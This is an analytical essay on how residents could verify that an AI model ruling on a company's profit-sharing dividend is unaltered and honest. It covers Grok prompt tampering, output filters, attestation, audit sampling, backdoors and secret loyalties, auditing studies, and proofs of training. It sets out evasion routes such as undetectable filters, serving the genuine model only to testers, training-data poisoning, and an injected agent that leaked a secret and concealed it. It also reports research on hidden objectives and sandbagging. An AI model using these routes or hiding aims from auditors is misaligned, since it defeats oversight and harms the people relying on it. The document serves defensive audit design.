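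xAI's statement appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text.

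Users noticed the change within hours because it was conspicuous. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok raised the subject even when people asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's statistics. An instruction about doubtful income would affect a few lines in one set of accounts, and people outside the operator might never read the result.

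### Whether the published prompts were the ones in use

Outsiders could read the prompts xAI published on GitHub and see when xAI edited them, but they could not confirm that Grok was using those prompts, because nothing connected the published text to the servers running Grok.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which a later post on its X account attributed to several lines in its instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison, an independent AI researcher, pointed out that one of those lines never appeared in the history of the published prompts. Willison also noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and recommended that it do so automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Outsiders learned of the gap only because the explanation on X quoted the missing text.

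Asking the model for its instructions is not a reliable check either. One user reported that a more expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later wrote that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user had apparently extracted might have come from a web search.

Grok's prompt may not have been the only thing that changed. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 Grok no longer named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The outlet suspected further training or adjustments to the output, but had no direct evidence. In July xAI blamed a code change that it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. If that explanation is right, a digest of Grok's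 weights would have matched both before and after the change.

The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked xAI which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced. Still, of the eight developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not the service it sells to programmers.

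### A filter on the answer

An operator can also edit the model's output without changing its instructions. In the simplest case, a program receives the order for $10 billion and passes on one for $9 billion. A signature made inside the protected machine would expose the change, provided no program could edit the order before the machine signed it.

A filter can also work while the model is writing. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Camargo proves that a filter can turn the model's probabilities P into any others, Q, by adding log(Q/P) to each score, as long as P gives some chance to every token that Q does. Suppose the enforcing model would classify a licence fee as profit 80% of the time. Adding ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ −0.69 to the score for "profit" and ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10 to the score for "not profit" lowers the probability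 of "profit" to 40%.

A model retrained to classify the fee as profit 40% of the time would give the same answers as the original model with a filter, so no one can tell from the answers alone which change the operator made. An operator who added a filter and was accused of changing the model could truthfully produce a matching digest, because the weights would be unchanged. The promise should therefore forbid undeclared changes to any part of the system, including its software. Rerunning the ruling with the published weights and settings would expose the filter, as would reading the source code of the software that ran.

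If the filter is itself an AI model, it needs its own commitment. Song notes that a proof about the main model does not cover content from other models, such as separate classifiers.

### A faithful ruling on false accounts

If the accounts show only $45 billion in profit, the attestation for the $9 billion order will be valid, a zero-knowledge proof will pass, and rival operators running the same model on the same accounts will all get the same result. Song explicitly states that the proof does not cover whether information from outside tools is true.

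Only evidence from outside the operator's books can expose this. Customers know what they paid, banks know what they transferred, and foreign tax offices may have received different figures.

The accounts may also contain text that the model treats as an instruction. The operator writes the descriptions in its own accounts, so it could influence the ruling without changing the official prompt. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, demonstrated the danger with an AI agent whose user had told it a secret and asked it not to share it. The agent read a web page containing a malicious instruction, sent the secret to an outsider, and gave the user an ordinary answer that didn't reveal the leak. If the signed report includes a digest of everything the model read, auditors can later demand that exact text and check it for such instructions.

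### One model for the inspectors and another for January

The operator could also keep the original model running for inspectors and send the real accounts to a lenient one. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software ran the full emissions controls only during tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces limits on vehicle emissions. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

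Investigators discovered the software after researchers measured emissions away from the test bench. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, who in 2014 found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests. The EPA then added screening for such software to its own checks.

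Testers of AI services try to get the same kind of evidence by making their questions look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to make it hard for a provider to recognise the tester and switch to the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) warns that a provider can also evade auditors who check only answers produced without randomness, by running the right model for those answers and a worse one for everything else.

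The researchers could test Volkswagen's cars on public roads, but the enforcing model makes its real rulings once a year, on accounts that only the operator may have. Even if the operator commits to a trace of the model's internal state before the auditors ask their questions, the operator can still run a second model. The evidence therefore has to come from the January ruling itself and link the accounts and the model to the order that the bank receives.

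### What random checks can catch

Auditors who cannot check every decision often check a random sample. If a share f of decisions is false, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The chance that n checks find at least one false decision is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of decisions falsified | Decisions checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
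| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

If a modification affects a fraction f of the system's answers, auditors need about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of detecting it. *DiFR* recommends occasional random checks for ordinary AI services because a wrong setting usually affects every answer and so shows up in a small sample.

Suppose the enforcing model also decides 9,999 individual claims a year, each worth $1,000. Together they are worth about $10 million, a thousandth of the annual dividend. Auditors who pick 300 of the 10,000 decisions at random have a 3% chance of including the $10 billion dividend ruling. If they instead select decisions in proportion to the money involved, a single draw has a 99.9% chance of picking it, so they may as well check that ruling every year and use random samples for the small claims.

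A large fine could not easily make up for a low chance of detection. If the operator gains $1 billion by cheating and must repay it plus a fine when caught, a 3% chance of detection deters it only if the fine exceeds $32 billion. For comparison, Volkswagen's criminal penalty was $2.8 billion. With a 95% chance of detection, a fine of $53 million would be enough.

The same formula gives a higher chance of detection when auditors sample the payments behind the false ruling instead of sampling rulings. Only one decision in 10,000 is false, but that decision leaves out a tenth of the profit. If the operator hid that tenth by omitting payments from customers, auditors could select 30 payments from the customers' records, in proportion to their size, and look for each in the operator's accounts. The chance of finding at least one missing payment would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Sampling from the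 operator's accounts would not work, because the missing payments are not recorded there.

### Attesting the whole configuration

Supporters of attestation accept that a digest of the weights is too narrow, and want the chip to measure everything that can affect the answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is software that checks an AI agent's actions or answers against safety rules. Users of a remote agent usually cannot tell whether its developer has left the guardrail on.

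Jin and colleagues put the guardrail inside a public wrapper program that all the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through.

1. The protected machine measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings.
2. The developer loads the private agent, which the machine does not measure.
3. The wrapper passes the user's request x to the agent, applies the guardrail, and produces the response r.
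4. The machine signs the measurement together with Hash(x, r), a digest of the request and response.

A user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the reported one. In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code ten times, the signed report 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. The protected version took 25–38% longer to run the guardrail and generate responses. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

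In this system the agent stays secret and unmeasured, but the residents would need the measurement to cover the enforcing model's weights, its instructions, any filter and the rule for picking tokens. Only the accounts should enter later, and the program should treat them purely as data. The model would also have to run on the protected machine. Jin and colleagues sent all their model calls to outside services, so their report identified the service the program called, but not the weights the service used.

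They also warn against treating such a proof as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, rates attested answers as a near-term option. It estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years, mostly by connecting existing protected machines to their AI services.

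Even if attestation works correctly, the operator could run two genuine copies of the approved system, give one the accounts showing $50 billion and the other the accounts showing $45 billion, and then show the auditors the first copy's order and the bank the second copy's. Both copies' attestation reports would be valid. Shiina and colleagues solve a similar problem, in which a provider records its actions in one attested log and shows users another. In their design, each log has its own key, users check that the AI service is bound to the log with that key, and the service can't release any data until the log confirms an entry. In their tests, this added 0.44% to task time. The residents could require the enforcing model to enter its order in one agreed log before sending it, and the bank could accept only the first order entered for each year.

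### Accounts signed by outsiders

False accounts would be harder to pass off if the promise required some of the figures to come from people other than the operator. Each large customer would sign a statement of what it paid, and each bank would sign a statement of what it received on the operator's behalf. The enforcing model's software would check the signatures and compare the totals with the operator's accounts before starting the ruling.

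To hide $5 billion of sales, the operator would then need the help of many customers, or at least of its bank. But a signature only shows who supplied a figure, and the figure can still be false. An affiliate the operator controls could sign an invoice for $5 billion of consulting that never happened, and the accounts would show a real payment. The auditors would have to find out who owns the supplier and whether anybody did the work. The software could at least help them by listing every cost that only an affiliate has signed for.

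Small customers are harder, because an operator may have hundreds of millions of them. Card companies and payment processors could sign for groups of customers, and the auditors could ask a random sample to confirm what they paid.

### A bank that obeys one key

The last way to change the outcome, and the easiest to expose, is to ignore the signed order. If the log contains an order for $10 billion but 10 million residents each receive $900, anyone can calculate that $1 billion is missing.

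Attested signatures can keep false orders out of the payment system. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a program that carries requests to AI services and signs a record of each one. The client checks that the signing key belongs to an attested program with the expected measurement, then accepts only records signed with that key. The setup checks took about 5 milliseconds each, and the client accepted signed records for all 30 live requests in the trial. A bank that followed the same rule would reject an order from a lenient model on another machine, unless the operator could forge the attestation.

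That trial did not involve money, however, and a payment can fail because the account is empty. A bank that rejects every false order still pays nothing if the operator never deposits the $10 billion. The promise could instead require the operator's income to go to the bank first and let the operator withdraw its own $40 billion only after a valid ruling. The operator would then have a strong reason to want the order signed and obeyed. A government that owed the dividend might still change the law or take over the bank.

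### Giving residents the capital

The residents would depend less on a payment order if they owned what produces the income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, arranges proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens over capital.

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing |
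| Universal basic income | Their votes for the government that pays them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares, through the state |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and any votes attached |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Physical equipment that they can direct, shut down or destroy |

The residents' dividend is close to a basic income, because residents receive cash and control none of the machines. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that such payments will not last once citizens' labour is worth little. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites needed workers and city workers could organise and strike. A kill switch would give citizens a power similar to striking after robots had taken over the work.

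Trammell and Ho also give the opposing view. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, and wealthy taxpayers support a legal system that punishes those among them who cheat. Citizens with a basic income could also buy shares if they wanted more security. Trammell and Ho reply that people might save too little, that widespread ownership protects everybody from concentrated power, and that a state might arrange such ownership more cheaply.

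If the residents owned 20% of the operator's shares, the operator could not simply pay them $900 and other shareholders $1,000 for the same number of shares. But its managers would still calculate the profit and could move it to an affiliate that the residents did not own. The other shareholders could also outvote the residents, although Trammell and Ho mention ownership rules that let a minority veto certain changes. The residents would no longer need an enforcing model, but they would still need honest accounts and a court.

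Kill switches would not depend on a court, but they might give the residents less leverage than a strike. Suppose each resident owns equipment that earns $1,000 a year, of which the operator pays the resident $900 and keeps $100. A resident who switches it off loses $900, while the operator loses only $100. The threat becomes serious if the rest of the operator's business depends on that equipment, or if millions of residents act together. The residents would also have to verify that the switches still worked and that nobody else could use them. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the "immense risks" of attaching such devices to critical infrastructure, and use the idea mainly to illustrate how far control over capital could go.

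### Rehearsals with planted faults

Rehearsals of the whole process, including the bank, would show whether the residents' auditors can spot changes outside the weights. An independent team would make up test accounts and secretly plant one fault in some rehearsals and none in others. The fault could be an altered instruction, a filter, falsified accounts, a second model or an ignored order. After each rehearsal, the auditors would have to decide whether the residents had received the right amount and, if not, find the cause.

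If the auditors caught all 59 planted faults of one kind, the organisers could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than 5% of similar faults, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Testing all five kinds would take 295 rehearsals, plus fault-free runs to measure false alarms. Most of this could run automatically, but the auditors would have to investigate the false accounts by hand.

A system that could detect the rehearsals could pass them all and still pay the wrong amounts in January. After the first real payment, the auditors should collect the signed records from customers, banks and suppliers, run their own copy of the original model on them, and compare the result with the money that reached the residents. If the amounts match and the records are complete, the residents received what the original model would have awarded them that year, even if another model wrote the order.

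## Was the model free of hidden aims when it was committed?

The original model might underpay too. Suppose that a few months before signing the promise, the operator trains the enforcing model to overlook a tenth of the profit, then publishes the model's digest. Every later check for changes will pass because the model is the original, and the digest doesn't reveal the intentions of whoever trained the model.

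Good checks for later changes give an operator more reason to alter the model before publishing the digest. The operator then has to succeed only once to gain $30 billion over a thirty-year promise, and the residents' later checks keep the altered model in place. If it instead altered the model every year, it would have to get past the auditors each time to gain $1 billion.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

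*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes three kinds of hidden behaviour that serve whoever put them there. It mainly covers foreign attacks on models that the US government uses, but the distinction also applies to the dividend.

| Kind | What the model does | Example for the dividend | How easily auditors could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
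| Systematic bias | Leans the same way on a whole subject | Usually classifies doubtful income as "not profit" | Fairly easily, by asking many questions on the subject |
| Backdoor | Behaves normally until a particular trigger appears | Rules correctly unless the accounts contain a certain phrase | With difficulty, since it can stay dormant during tests |
| Secret loyalty | Looks for ways to advance one party's interests in any situation | Chooses whichever reading of the accounts saves the operator most without looking odd | With the greatest difficulty |

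It is easier to find a possible bias in a model than to agree that it is a bias. Banerjee and Aarne warn that any judgement of what is neutral is partly subjective. Honest accountants can disagree about a licence fee, for example. The parties could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the right answers to a few thousand sample items before they commit to a model.

A backdoor would suit this operator well because the operator writes the accounts the model reads. It could pay honestly for ten years, then use the backdoor when the first very large payment is due. Until then, the model's rulings would contain no trace of the backdoor.

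Banerjee and Aarne consider full secret loyalties the most severe threat in the long term. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but could gain both in the near future.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting faults in how its answers were scored, and asked four teams to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data; the team that could only question the model failed.

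Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the difference between the teams that succeeded and the one that failed matters to the residents. An operator that lets auditors only question the enforcing model gives them the same access as the team that failed.

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to settle on an early guess and stop looking elsewhere. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal workings, and a search engine for the training data. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so both rates may overstate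 the agents' ability.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

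With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. White-box tools helped with some of the easier models but on average worsened results on the more thoroughly trained ones, partly because the investigator followed false leads in the tools' noisy output. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

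These results seem to conflict with the earlier game and with Banerjee and Aarne, who argue that black-box testing is inadequate and that white-box methods can often find backdoors it misses. But the best black-box tools in AuditBench need unusual control over the model, such as the ability to make it continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. Anyone with the weights can do both, but a commercial chat service may not allow either, so access to the weights can help even auditors who never look inside the model.

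The residents' auditors would have a harder task than AuditBench's investigator in one respect, because they would have to decide whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. All 56 of AuditBench's models had a planted one, so the main results also don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow retraining may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

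*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient search will find, even with full access to the weights. So auditors who search the enforcing model and find no backdoor have not proved that it has none.

### What favours the defenders

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls for more research and argues that the problem is tractable. A secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, so defenders know what kind of thing to look for. They don't have that clue when an AI system develops bad aims by accident.

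For the dividend, the likely beneficiary of a hidden aim is the operator. Auditors could give the model two identical sets of accounts, one in the operator's name and one in the name of an invented company. If the model calculates that the invented company owes $10 billion and the operator owes $9 billion, that is evidence of favouritism. But knowing the likely beneficiary may not be enough. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that loyalties planted in models of up to 32 billion parameters mostly escaped black-box audits even when the auditors knew whom they favoured. The comparison would also miss leniency towards a type of income that only the operator has, because both sets of accounts would include that income.

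Defenders can also plant a similar leniency in copies of a clean model, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in the enforcing model. This works best if they guess roughly how the operator planted the leniency.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy AI systems from several companies and use them to check each other's work, because an attacker who compromises one may not have reached the others. For example, the enforcing model and two unrelated models could each read the operator's accounts every January. If the enforcing model ordered $9 billion and the other two arrived at about $10 billion, a court could examine the items on which they differed. Models without hidden aims will sometimes disagree too, so a gap would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove fraud.

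The residents could go further and insist on using an enforcing model that an unrelated company published before anyone proposed the promise. Its makers would have had no reason to favour this operator. The model might be less capable than the operator's own, but classifying income may not require the best model available.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe *AI control*, which means using a model safely without assuming it is honest, by monitoring it and restricting what it can do. An enforcing model is easier to control because its job is narrow. It could list every item it excluded from profit, and accountants could review the hundred largest exclusions before the bank paid.

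### Records of how the model was made

If the operator trains the model itself, the residents will want to know how. Most of the safeguards in *AI Integrity* protect an honest developer from spies, dishonest employees and contaminated data. Banerjee and Aarne recognise that executives may be the culprits, since senior people can often override security controls and find a business reason for unusual access. A dishonest operator is unlikely to filter out training examples that it added on purpose, and its training records are useful to the residents only if outsiders can check them.

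*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record, sign and tie to the finished model's digest:

- the datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the other software installed at the time
- the training settings and random seeds
- the type of hardware and its drivers
- the start and end times, a digest of the training logs, and the digests of the resulting files

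Banerjee and Aarne would also keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, log every filter applied to it, and require several people to approve any change. The residents should appoint at least one of the approvers for the enforcing model.

Signed records can still be incomplete, since the operator could list nine datasets and leave out the tenth. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

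Even a complete dataset may be too large to inspect. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of such documents, an attacker would need a thousand times as many, which would still be only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. They also cite poisoned examples that passed a filter given a full description of the attack.

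Inspection is more promising for fine-tuning, which can use far less data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although the monitor became less precise as that share fell. The parties could start from a public model and limit the operator to 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Ten accountants could divide these among themselves and, at five minutes per example, read them all in a little over a week.

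The auditors would then need to know that the operator used those 5,000 examples and no others. The simplest way to check is for several parties to repeat the fine-tuning and compare the resulting digests. As with rerunning a decision, this requires software that performs every calculation in the same order. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable training runs a promising direction that needs more research.

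*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method for checking training that outsiders can't repeat. The trainer's software computes a small fingerprint of the weights after each update and adds it to a signed chain of records. It also replays randomly chosen updates to confirm that the recorded data produces the recorded change. If it replays 1% of updates, a trainer who slips in 300 false ones has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of avoiding detection by the replays. With ten false updates, the chance is about 90%, which is why the fingerprints are designed to expose changes confined to a few weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, keeping the records made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

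How much outsiders can check depends on what the trainer publishes. With the weights alone, they can check whether particular test data went into the training. If the trainer also discloses the data and the procedure, they can check the training data itself. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify a disguised program that signs the records. Since that program runs on the trainer's own machine, residents who distrust attested chips have little reason to trust it more. According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers showed that a cheat could forge training logs that passed the checks of an older scheme, Proof-of-Learning, with less work than honest training would take.

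### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A mathematical proof would not depend on such a program. Allen and colleagues explain that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, many steps involve chance, and the whole calculation is orders of magnitude more complex. An earlier estimate put the computational overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself.

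In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a blueprint that they think would avoid most of this cost.

1. Before training, the developer publishes digests of the data, the initial weights and the model's architecture.
2. During training, the developer's machines publish digests of selected intermediate results. A device that the auditor trusts hashes the traffic between the machines.
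3. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer repeats it on ordinary GPUs and proves, without revealing the data or the weights, that the committed inputs lead to the recorded results.

The saving comes from proving only samples, and from using the proof system to check results that the GPUs have already calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs calculate in a fixed order.

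Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. The design covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and only for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning in *post-training*, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly, and note that an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it. The operator has that access, so residents should worry most about the stage the design leaves out.

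Proofs of fine-tuning are more advanced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA can prove one step of a common, efficient kind of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. Proving a thousand steps would take one GPU about three days, and someone would still have to combine the separate proofs into one for the whole run.

If the data has to stay secret, a developer could also use a proof to answer questions about it. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data. For example, the residents' auditors might ask how many training examples mention the operator's affiliates.

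The operator could still train 100 versions of the model with different random seeds, each with its own valid proof, and commit to the one that happened to be most lenient. To prevent this, a public lottery should choose the seeds after the operator has committed to its data and code.

### Years of scrutiny

Publishing the weights lets auditors keep searching after the promise takes effect. The operator has to hide any backdoor using techniques available when it publishes the digest, but auditors can use tools developed ten or twenty years later. If each year's search had an independent 10% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance of finding it within thirty years would be 96%. The real figure would be lower, because searches with similar tools tend to miss the same things. Even so, an operator considering a backdoor in 2026 would have to worry that later methods could expose it.

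The weights are more useful with other information about training. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test defenders who have the weights and know which behaviour to fear, but lack training data, a clean model for comparison, and certainty that a backdoor exists. The residents would be in roughly that position if the operator published only the weights.

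*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The detector flagged every backdoored model in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, because their training had used a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. Researchers who wanted to use such a detector on the enforcing model would need clean models trained in a similar way to compare it with, so the operator should also publish the model's training settings and starting weights.

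Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check a model that a government operates. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that in the United States, every institution now able to check government AI for hidden loyalties belongs to the executive branch, which could itself benefit from those loyalties. A foreign university with a copy of the weights could search them without that government's permission.

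A late discovery helps the residents only if they can recover the money. The promise should require the operator to keep its accounts and, if anyone finds a planted flaw, to rerun all past years on a corrected model and pay the difference with interest. If a backdoor was used every year and discovered after ten, the operator would then owe $10 billion plus interest, whereas without this requirement the discovery would only end the fraud.

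### Blind trials with clean and flawed models

Residents can't judge how much to trust a clean audit unless they know how often auditors miss a planted flaw and how often they wrongly accuse a clean model. Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator planted a flaw, and the auditors wrongly accuse 5% of clean models.

| Share of flawed models that the auditors catch | Chance of a flaw if they find nothing | Chance of a flaw if they report one |
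|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 58% | 4.7% | 56% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

The first two detection rates are close to what Sheshadri and colleagues found for their hardest models and their best tool. The 5% rate of false accusations against models without hidden aims is an assumption. At a detection rate of 22%, a clean audit barely reduces the court's suspicion, and two out of three accusations are false.

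A blind trial could measure how often auditors miss a flaw and how often they flag a clean model. The organisers would train 60 clean versions of the enforcing model and 60 with planted flaws, varying the training settings in both groups, and give them to the auditors in random order. The auditors would have the access the promise allows and would not know how many models were flawed. A perfect score would put both error rates below 5% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the rehearsals. Measuring separate miss rates for biases, backdoors and secret loyalties with the same precision would require 60 flawed models of each kind.

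Existing trials are too small to show how often auditors would detect a hidden aim. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, used ten models and one team of auditors, and acknowledges that it cannot estimate detection rates. Several techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were deliberately underperforming. AI auditors could repeat a trial many times, though the paper judged that people were still better at detection.

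The organisers also have to keep accidental clues from the auditors. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models. The researchers first confirmed that flawed and clean versions of all 32 models returned answers in the same form. They also logged every query and read the ones where the auditor seemed to be examining the testing software instead of the model.

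The people who plant the flaws would need a large prize for each one the auditors miss, as in the contests to forge a chip's evidence. The parties should hold this trial of the auditors before they choose an enforcing model. If the auditors catch only a fifth of the flaws, the residents should refuse any model that the operator helped to train.
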